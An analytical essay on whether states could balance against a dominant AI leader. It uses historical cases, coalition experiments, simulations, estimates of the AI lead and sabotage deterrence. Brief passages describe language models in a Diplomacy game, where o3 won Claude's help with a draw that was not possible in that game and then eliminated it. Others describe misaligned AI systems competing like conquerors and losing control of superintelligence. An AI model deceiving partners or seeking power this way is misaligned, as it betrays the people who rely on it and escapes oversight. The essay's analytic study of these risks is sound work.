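As Walt's theory predicts, most other strong states sided with the leader. Ten western European countries and Canada joined the United States in NATO in April 1949. Britain also hedged, deciding in January 1947 to build its own bomb after Congress had stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets. The balancing objection would therefore have predicted the wrong mechanism. The Soviet Union saw the lead, felt threatened and acted in time, but mostly by itself, so it hardly mattered whether a coalition would hold together. It had time because the United States had few bombs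 and chose to wait.

### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, no other state or likely alliance could match American military power. Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne both expected new great powers to restore a balance fairly quickly. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted they had been wrong about the timing. He gave three reasons. Other major powers had motives to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had serious problems at home. Balancing is also harder against a state that is already dominant than against one that is still rising.

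The last of these is the most relevant to an AI singleton. A coalition against a dominant power needs a member strong enough to attract the others and shield them from reprisals, which Layne calls a "coalition magnet". Without one, the first country to organise resistance can expect punishment before anyone helps it. An AI leader would face no coalition magnet if it got well ahead before its rivals reacted.

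Other scholars thought balancing had merely changed form. In 2005 Robert Pape and T.V. Paul published separate articles on soft balancing, the use of diplomacy, trade, law and international institutions to restrain a power too strong to oppose with arms. Their main example was the American invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. Paul argued that major powers had not gone further because American dominance did not threaten their independence. The United States did not annex land, and most of the major powers had nuclear weapons to protect their homelands.

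Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth disagreed in the same issue of *International Security*. They examined the supposed cases of soft balancing and found more ordinary motives, such as Russia's wish to sell arms and reactors, domestic politics, and honest disagreement about whether invading Iraq was wise. In another article in that issue, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argued that soft balancing was indistinguishable from the friction that always exists between governments. They thought the other major powers had the resources to build a military coalition but no reason to, because America was hostile only to terrorists and a few small states.

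The critics have the stronger argument about definitions. A French government that thought the war foolish would have voted against it even if America had been half as strong, so the vote is weak evidence of balancing. Soft balancing also achieved little here, since the invasion went ahead in March 2003 without the Turkish front. It can hinder a leader only while the leader needs something others can refuse, such as bases, customers or votes.

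But the critics disagree about why no military coalition formed, and this disagreement matters more for AI. If Wohlforth's threshold argument is right, a big enough lead protects the leader however it behaves, whereas if Lieber and Alexander are right, a coalition could still form if the leader changed its conduct.

Layne rejected the idea that good behaviour could reassure others for long. A state that misjudges a rival's intentions can find allies or leave the problem to someone else when power is fairly even, but the same mistake could be fatal when one state is far ahead. He therefore expected others to pay more attention to what the leader could do than to what it seemed to want. He thought balancing had been delayed and was already taking forms other than alliances. One was economic prebalancing, in which a state closes the gap in wealth and technology before it builds up its forces.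 He put China in this category. Another was "leash-slipping", his term for when a state that does not fear attack by the leader builds up its military strength so that it can act independently.

China's later growth fits his forecast. At market exchange rates, its economy grew from about 6% of America's in 1991 to more than 60% in 2024, and it greatly expanded its navy and nuclear force. But China had many reasons to get rich besides restraining the United States. If a country's growth counts as balancing whenever a stronger power exists, the theory is almost impossible to disprove.

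In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Stephen Walt made a more testable prediction, that military balancing against a single dominant power was unlikely unless that power began "a major effort to expand". In January 2026, with President Donald Trump claiming Greenland and threatening allies with tariffs, Walt suggested in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that this condition had been met. He argued that allies had stayed loyal after the Cold War out of habit and uncertainty, because American protection was a good deal, and because Washington's worst impulses were directed at other countries. In his view, Trump's territorial claims against Canada, Denmark and Panama had changed this. He cited the call by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, for middle-ranking countries to unite, and Carney's new partnership with China.

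The timing favours Walt's theory over Waltz's, because American behaviour had changed much more than American power. But his evidence was only a few weeks old and consisted of speeches, trade arrangements and attempts to depend less on the United States. These are closer to hedging than to forming a coalition that could defeat an opponent. Walt acknowledged that leaders in Britain, South Korea and NATO had first tried flattery and small concessions, because opposing the United States was expensive and hard to organise.

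Everyone could see America's lead after 1991, but most strong states did not feel threatened by it, at least until recently. They did not try to balance against it, so we don't know whether they would have been strong, quick and united enough to succeed.

### Where AI differs from these cases

Of these leaders, only Cortés was in a position at all like an AI company's. He was a private adventurer with a government above him, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés beat that force because it was camped on a distant coast and its soldiers would change sides for gold. An AI company's government is close by and could intervene much sooner.

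Comparing Cortés to an AI system acting for itself requires further assumptions. *Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on LessWrong, lists several, including that developers fail to give AI systems the aims they intended, that competing systems emerge, and that some of these systems expect to become weaker relative to their rivals. None of these assumptions is certain. People can also test an AI system before relying on it, whereas Tlaxcala could not test Spanish rule. But they might repeat Tlaxcala's mistake by testing how well the system helps them against a familiar enemy and learning little about what it would do after they had won.

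Atomic bombs are a poor guide to advanced AI in two opposite ways. They could destroy a city but could not find hidden laboratories, govern a conquered country or design better bombs. Advanced AI might help with all of these, so a monopoly on it could be worth far more than America's monopoly on the bomb was. But AI might also be easier to steal. Soviet spies obtained the design of a bomb, and their country then took four years to make the material for it. A spy who copied the files of a finished AI model would have the working product, and a country with enough suitable chips could run it almost immediately.

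Napoleon's defeated enemies could recover because he could not watch them closely. He limited Prussia's army to 42,000 men in 1808, but Prussia rotated recruits through the ranks to build up a trained reserve, which it used against him in 1813. A leader whose AI systems could read a country's communications and monitor its factories would be much more likely to notice such a buildup. It is unclear how well this would work against a country determined to hide its preparations, but a beaten coalition might not get the six further attempts that France's enemies had.

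## Experiments and simulations with people, programs and language models

In a laboratory, researchers can choose how strong the leader is and repeat the contest, which is impossible with historical cases such as the Napoleonic Wars. The simplest version has three players of unequal strength, and the weaker two must decide whether to unite.

### Three players and a board

The sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of such three-person groups in 1956. Shelly's *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation* lists the theory's assumptions: a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to; every member would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none; and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

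Suppose the players have strengths of 3, 2 and 2. A weaker player who joins the strongest helps to control the third, but falls under the strongest player's control. If the two weaker players join forces, they control the strongest and neither controls the other, so Caplow expected that coalition. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, he expected the weakest player to form a winning pair with either of the others. With 3, 1 and 1, he expected no coalition, because the two weaker players cannot match the strongest even together.

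The psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff turned this into a board game in 1957. *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) describes the rules. Three men raced counters along a path of 67 spaces for a prize of 100 points. At each throw of a die, every player moved the number thrown multiplied by his strength, so the strongest was certain to win if all three played alone. Any two players could combine at any time if they agreed how to divide the prize, and they then added their strengths and moved a joint counter. Thirty groups each played three games with each of six patterns of strength, for a total of 90 games per pattern.

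| Strengths | Can the other two together outweigh the strongest? | Games with a coalition | Games without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 80 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 2 | Yes | 89 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | Yes | 79 | 11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | Yes | 88 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | No | 28 | 62 |
| 4, 2, 1 | No | 30 | 60 |

Players formed coalitions in 93% of the games in which two of them could overturn the result, and in 32% of the games in which no two could. They also tended to choose the partner Caplow expected. The two weaker players combined in 64 of the 90 games with strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and in 59 of those with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. If all pairs had been equally likely, each figure would have been about 30.

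This is a small-scale example of the third condition of the balancing objection, since rivals mostly resist when they are strong enough together and mostly give up when they are not. But the game makes it unusually easy to judge whether they are strong enough, because each player could read the others' strengths and add them up, and partners lost nothing by working together. The rivals of an AI leader would have to guess both their combined strength and what they would lose by working together.

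The 58 coalitions that could not change the winner are harder to explain. Shelly suggests that players who moved between patterns came to value coalitions for their own sake. The same thirty groups played all 540 games, so the counts are much less independent than they would be if a different group had played each game.

### Whether the players understood their position

Harold Kelley and A. John Arrowood objected in 1960 that the players had misunderstood the numbers. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two players together beat the third, so the player with 4 needs a partner as much as the player with 2 does. By that reasoning, all three have equal power and each pair should form equally often. Kelley and Arrowood had groups play with these strengths twenty times, and the pairs formed more equally in the later games. When they gave players real power in proportion to their numbers, Caplow's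 pattern returned and grew stronger with repetition.

Vinacke and three colleagues tested the objection in 1966 by explaining the true distribution of power to their players. Players did not generally shift towards forming each possible coalition equally often, although those who understood the explanation best moved in that direction. Wilke and Mulder, in *Coalition formation on the gameboard* (1971), found that the strongest player misperceived his power no more than the other two did.

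If Kelley and Arrowood are right, inexperienced players ally against whoever looks strongest, whether or not that apparent strength affects the outcome. An AI company that published impressive test results might then attract more opposition than one that published less but had better systems.

Kline identified three other features of these experiments that could have produced their results. The strongest player had higher status because he won if nobody combined. The first pair to agree won, so everyone was in a hurry. And the prize was worth very little. Komorita and Kravitz (1981) partly answer the objection about the prize, though their stakes were also far smaller than national survival. They had 126 male undergraduates play three-person games for points exchangeable for small prizes or for up to $4 in cash, and the incentives had no significant effect on which coalitions formed.

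Letting the strongest player win by default may be a flaw in a test of Caplow's theory, but it suits the AI case well, because the leader also wins under the singleton hypothesis if its rivals do nothing.

Shelly's own experiment did not let players talk. Forty triads sat in separate rooms, proposed alliances with switches and lights, and had ten turns to reach one. Each triad played one game with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 and another with 3, 2 and 2. Only 7 of the 80 games ended without a coalition. The weaker two combined in 25 of the 40 games with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, about the same rate as in 1957. With 3, 2 and 2, they combined in only 17 of 40, and in 19 one of them joined the strongest player instead. So the readiness to form some coalition persisted under the new method more than the tendency to form one against the strongest player.

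Players' motives also affected which coalitions formed. When Vinacke repeated the original experiment with women, they often formed coalitions of all three players, shared the prize equally and agreed to take turns. Such a coalition has no opponent, so it is the game's equivalent of Bostrom's world republic. The difference between the sexes may be partly due to the players sitting round a table, because Shelly and two colleagues found no such difference in a similar game whose players could not see each other.

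### When partners can leave

Coalitions in the early experiments were permanent, which made them safer than any real alliance. Preston let players break their coalitions. Forty groups of three each played 30 games, with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. A winning coalition had to share the prize, but a player who won alone kept all of it, so a player whose coalition had helped them get far enough ahead had a reason to leave.

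Players kept their coalitions in most games but broke them in many. Groups told to compete and groups told to cooperate both mostly chose strong partners at first. The competitive groups continued to do so, while the cooperative groups shifted towards weaker partners, though the shift was not statistically significant. Choosing strong partners was a mistake, since players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents scored higher.

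Preston had predicted this error, because a player who expects an alliance to be temporary wants the partner who will help him advance fastest and overlooks how hard that partner will be to beat afterwards. Preston's competitive players did not correct the error in 30 games. A government might likewise join an AI leader to advance quickly, planning to become independent once it had caught up with everyone else.

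Another of Vinacke's variations better supports the balancing objection. He kept a running score over a series of games, and the two players who were behind tended to ally against the leader, whatever strengths they held in that game. Everyone could see the totals, and a lead did not make the next game easier to win. A lead in AI would be more dangerous to leave alone, because it could add to the leader's strength in the next round, but it would also be harder to see and to reverse.

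Results become less clear with more players. Richard Willis extended the game to groups of four and found only weak support for his predictions, which he attributed to the greater number of possible coalitions. The sociologist William Gamson had groups of five act out a political convention, and they tended to form coalitions with just enough strength to win. That makes sense when partners divide a fixed prize, since a smaller coalition leaves more for each. Against a leader whose strength is growing, such a coalition would soon be too weak.

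### Simulated states

In computer simulations, unlike in the board game, conquest makes the winner stronger in the next war. Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early one in the 1970s, *Machiavelli in Machina*. Its world was a map of hexagons, each a state with some amount of power. A state that judged itself stronger than a neighbour could attack it, both sides could look for allies, and the winner took power and territory from the loser. In many runs one state ended up with the entire map.

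Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed this kind of model in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). They compared governments that attack whenever they expect to win with governments that weigh the costs or oppose whoever threatens the balance. Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Polarity* (1994) let states absorb one another, so the number of great powers resulted from the simulation rather than being assumed. He found that fierce competition for power, which Waltz expected to produce a balance, could instead leave a single dominant state.

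An example simpler than any of these models shows why the rules matter so much. One state has 12 units of strength and five others have 10 each. A state attacks if it is stronger than its opponent, and the winner adds the loser's strength to its own.

| Conquests so far | Leader, if it keeps all it conquers | Leader, if it keeps half | All surviving rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 50 |
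| 1 | 22 | 17 | 40 |
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 30 |
| 3 | 42 | 27 | 20 |

If nobody helps the victims, the leader conquers all five rivals one at a time, although it starts only 20% stronger than each of them, with 12 units against 10. If even one neighbour always defends a victim, the first attack fails because the leader's 12 units face 20. A coalition that forms after the first conquest can still win, with 40 units against 22, but one that forms after the second has 30 against 32 and loses. When occupation uses up half of what the leader conquers, the coalition can form after the second conquest and still win.

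The leader that keeps everything it conquers holds 35% of all strength after its first conquest. That is just over the one-third share at which Europe's powers usually began to unite, according to Levy and Thompson's figures. Rivals that waited until that point would have one turn to organise.

In all such models the programmer decides when states form alliances, so a simulation can show the consequences of a rule but not whether governments follow it. One way round this is to use human players. Van Belle (1998) did so in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, with a seven-player simulation of power politics played over the Internet, which allowed a very large number of runs. He tested predictions from the formal theory of Niou and Ordeshook, among others, and shared their strict definition of stability, under which every participant must survive. Preventing a singleton requires much less.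 If five of the seven players disappeared, the system would be unstable by this definition, but there would be no singleton if the remaining two could resist each other.

The simulated conquerors also give rivals a clearer warning than a leader that pulled ahead through research would. They grow mainly by taking over their neighbours, and each takeover alerts the next target.

### What language models recommend

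Another kind of test uses language models, which can read a description of a crisis and recommend a policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 scenarios written by specialists, of which 100 concerned alliances. Each alliance scenario offered a choice between balancing and one of three alternatives, which were bandwagoning, buck-passing and power maximisation (aggressively trying to become dominant oneself). The researchers inserted different countries into these scenarios to produce about 12,000 alliance questions.

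All seven models chose balancing at similar rates, and it was the most common recommendation to each of the five countries studied most closely: the United States, China, Britain, Russia and India. The other choices varied somewhat.

- Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least likely to recommend balancing to China, Britain and Russia, and recommended buck-passing more than the other models did.
- Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended power maximisation to China, the United States and India more often than the usual pattern, in which that option came last.
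- Three of the seven models made bandwagoning their second most frequent advice to Russia. For Britain it came third with every model.
- GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 did not depart from the general pattern in any way that the researchers singled out.

This is weaker support for the balancing objection than it appears. Balancing was an option in every question, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, while each alternative was an option in only some. If the three alternatives appeared equally often, a model that chose at random would also recommend balancing most often, 50% of the time compared with about 17% for each alternative.

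The scenarios can also define balancing in a way that helps the strongest power. In the published example, one great power dominates the world, a second is rising to challenge it, and a neighbour of the challenger must decide whether to "balance" against the challenger or join it. Balancing here means opposing the weaker of the two great powers, and in the scenario, success would leave the global order almost unchanged, so a model that chose to balance would be protecting the existing leader.

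The answer options in that example use the words "balance" and "bandwagon". Textbooks and journals often claim that states balance, so the advice of a model trained on them may repeat the theory instead of providing independent evidence for it. Jensen and colleagues suggest putting the same scenarios to scholars and officials, which would at least show whether the models' answers differ from those of the people whose writing they were trained on. The researchers tested the models only in English. They ran the commercial ones in December 2024, and developers have since released much more capable systems.

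Recommending a policy is also easier than carrying it out among rivals who make and break promises. The board game *Diplomacy* directly tests how well players can do the latter. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, so everyone can see how close the leader is to winning.

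In 2025 the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition that stopped it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 joined after o3 promised a four-way draw, which was not possible in that game. Then o3 turned on Claude, eliminated it and won.

One game is weak evidence, and the models' training data probably included strategy guides that tell players to stop the leader. But helpers have also defeated a front-runner and then taken its place in real history, as the Spanish did in Mexico and Rome did in Greece.

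## How large the lead in AI is, and how fast it could grow

Rivals in AI can't measure a lead directly, so they have to estimate it from test scores and chip shipments. By late 2026, most estimates put China's best models roughly half a year behind America's, while the leading American companies kept overtaking one another. A half-year lead could become far more dangerous if AI systems took over AI research and accelerated it.

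### How often the top place changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

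These figures exaggerate how often companies overtake each other, because a leading model sometimes loses its place to another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, then o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

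The lead was still changing hands at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By early December OpenAI had released GPT 6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #197* called the latest frontier model.

All these companies are American. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so the country has kept the lead for years even though no single company has.

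### How far behind the followers are

Many estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed models are American, so how far open-weight models trail closed ones is a fair estimate of how far China trails the United States.

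Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models overall between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which no model had been significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

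Governments have also tested models, particularly on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attack. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

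| Measured by | Follower and type of test | Date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
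| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch's October figure makes that less certain, although the two organisations use different tests.

Some analysts think China has nearly caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute believes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, cut the lag to a couple of weeks (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% of benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). But when the British and American AI institutes, UK AISI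 and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together, it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%. But they scored 42% and 80% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 21% and 57% on building attacks against a web browser's code. Easy tests can't separate strong models, because all of them score near the maximum. Public tests also overstate the ability of models that have been tuned to do well on them, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. A 3% gap in scores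 is therefore compatible with a lag of six months.

### Who has the computing power

The United States leads China by much more in chips than in models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models.) Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage higher, at roughly 16 to 1. The estimates may differ partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and some methods count these chips as Chinese while others count them as foreign.

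These shares could change quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to capacity double every nine months. At that rate, about half of the world's capacity at any time is less than nine months old. A country that lost access to new chips would fall far behind within a year, and one that found a large new supply could recover almost as fast.

The United States has 72% of the world's computing capacity, but that share is split among several competing companies, and no one has used it to overpower anybody. If computing capacity were the same thing as power, a coalition against the United States would already be hopeless, because the American share is well above Fiammenghi's upper threshold of about 45%.

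A large advantage in chips gives only a short lead in time, partly because each step up in capability needs several times as much computing power as the last, and partly because followers learn from the leader.

### How an intelligence explosion could widen the lead

An intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so keeps speeding up its own progress, could turn a lead of a few months into one that no coalition could overcome.

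In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined a feedback loop that needs no new chips. They suppose that AI systems do all the work of human AI researchers. Better software then makes these systems more capable, or lets more copies run on the same chips, which speeds up the search for further improvements. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort.

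Which effect wins depends on a number called r. It measures how many times software performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the research effort grows in proportion to performance, each doubling of performance takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating. With r at 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

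The table applies this to a four-month lead, using illustrative numbers, to show how much the result depends on r. The leader's first doubling takes one month, and the rival follows the same path four months later without copying anything.

| r | Time for the leader to improve about 1,000-fold (ten doublings) | Leader's advantage over the rival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 1.2 times |
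| 1.0 | 10 months | 16 times |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | About 180 times |
| 2.0 | 3.3 months | More than 1,000 times, because the rival has not yet started |

At 0.7, the lead almost disappears, because a four-month lead is small once a doubling takes more than a year. At 1.2, the rival would need about 180 allies of its own size.

In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. They let r fall as software approaches its physical limits, so progress eventually stops accelerating. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities depend largely on Davidson and Houlden's judgement about what to put into the model.

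Computing power may also limit research more than it does in the simple model. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this limit in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power, while in the other they hardly could. If the second version is right, a software explosion would stall early, and a country's share of the world's chips would determine how fast it could advance.

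Davidson has also asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world economically. If a country started with a quarter of world output and doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 10% a year, it would produce more than 90% of world output within six years. It could do this without attacking or threatening anyone. Its rivals might therefore never see the kind of aggressive act that, in Walt's theory, persuades states to balance, although six years would give them time to notice its growth.

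### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

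The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work instantly. Automation can therefore increase a lot with little visible effect, then speed up research greatly as the last human tasks disappear. Rivals who judged the danger by the pace of progress so far would get little warning.

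Overall AI progress has sped up. GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 about 150, a gain of 24 points in 29 months. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 by November 2026, another 24 points in about 15 months. AI's contribution to its own development may explain some of the speedup, but companies were also using far more chips, and the index does not distinguish between the two causes.

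When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. An 8-point gain took about ten months at the earlier pace of progress and about five at the later one. A follower could therefore cut its lag from ten months to five without getting any closer in capability. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

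### Leads that rivals cannot see

All these measurements leave out unreleased models. Epoch acknowledges that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the gap. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser and that OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers.

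Suppose a follower matches the leader's public models after six months, but the leader uses each model internally for six months before releasing it. The real lag is then twelve months. If capability grows 8-fold a year, the leader is 8 times as capable as the follower, although comparing the follower with the leader's public models would give a factor of only 2.8.

A software explosion would be particularly hard to detect, because satellite pictures of the data centre would look the same before and after.

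Some governments can learn more than others about how capable a model is. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. China is unlikely to get such access to an American company's unreleased models. American allies might get it, but they are the countries least likely to join a coalition against the United States.

Developers have begun to disclose a little more. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published a measure, tracked over time, of how well its underlying models predict text, and agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. These disclosures would help a rival only if the rival trusted the figures.

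### How the leader's discoveries spread

Diffusion is the main reason American leads have stayed short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely.

The best-known way for followers to catch up is distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a better one. They also buy or imitate the leader's training materials, and copy techniques the leader has shown to work, which spares them failed experiments. Spies can steal a company's secrets or its models. Other ideas spread through published research and conversations at parties in San Francisco.

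Staff also take knowledge with them when they move. Segal writes that China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. According to 80,000 Hours, more of the researchers who studied in China are now staying there to work.

The leader can close some of these channels. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. Delaying releases, even for safety reasons, would also hold Chinese companies back, because they would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it.

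An intelligence explosion inside one company would slow the diffusion of its advances when rivals most needed them to keep up. The company could use its best models for research without selling them, leaving rivals no outputs to copy. With AI doing the research, fewer employees would understand the latest methods, so rivals would have fewer people to hire or bribe. Rivals could still steal a model, but a country with a seventh of the leader's chips could run only about a seventh as many copies of it, and would fall behind again unless it got more chips.

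Diffusion also helps a coalition cooperate. When a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, every country gets the same system without negotiating an alliance or sharing secrets. They also avoid repeating the work, which would make a coalition less efficient. The leader can download the model too, but gains little from one that is months behind its own.

### What a lag of months amounts to

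Applying the formula G^τ, which converts a lag into a gap, with the same illustrative growth rates as before shows how much these estimates matter.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Gap if capability grows 8-fold a year | Gap if it grows 1,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Fedasiuk's view of Kimi K3 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | Epoch AI on open-weight models | 2 times | 10 times |
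| 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours on Chinese models | 3.1 times | 42 times |
| 9 months | Ahmed's upper figure for China | 4.8 times | 180 times |
| 13.5 months | ChinaTalk, if China could not follow American companies | 10 times | 2,400 times |

At 8-fold growth and a lag of six and a half months, four followers as capable as China could match the leader if they cooperated well. At 1,000-fold growth, the leader would outmatch 40 such followers. Every other country is further behind than China, so not even a group of four exists. Segal thinks that if AI can rapidly improve itself, middle-ranking powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up.

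Neither growth rate is a measurement, because capability has no natural unit. On CAISI's scale, for example, 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. A country whose AI has ten times the odds on a test is not ten times as powerful, since it still has to turn better models into better weapons. Even the hacking tests make attacks look easier than they are, because UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

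A follower's model can also be dangerous without matching the leader's. In October 2026 Epoch showed that GLM-5.3, then six to seven months behind in hacking, could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

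## How rivals might stop or restrain an AI leader

Rivals that cannot match a leader's AI may still be able to damage it. Ruining a training run takes less skill and money than building a better model, so sabotage could make up for a large gap in capability. Rivals could also rely on the nuclear weapons some already have, or press the leader to accept limits on how it uses its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

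In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers can already disable each other's most dangerous projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

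Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it loses control of the AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough, it can dominate its rivals. Both outcomes are bad for rivals, so they have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues made this argument in response to an American congressional commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project to build such AI. They point out that China could see the site from space and would not wait quietly for the result.

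Their ladder of possible responses runs from spying through secret sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or power plants, to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Each power would make its limits and likely responses known in advance, so nobody mistook an attack on a training run for the start of a wider war.

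This kind of balancing doesn't need a coalition, because a single capable rival could stop the leader. If four rivals each have an independent 50% chance of disabling a dangerous project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance that at least one does so is 34%.

To avoid such mistakes, rivals need to know what is happening inside a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a project's code and report only whether it complied with agreed limits. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, which is hard if one of them has much better AI.

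Setting clear limits is even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, such as 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each working 100 times as fast as a person. They distinguish this from AI that assists human researchers, but a company could move gradually from one to the other. If AI leads 26% of a laboratory's research this year and 60% next year, it is unclear when a rival should act. A low limit would forbid much ordinary work, but a high one might leave rivals too little time to respond.

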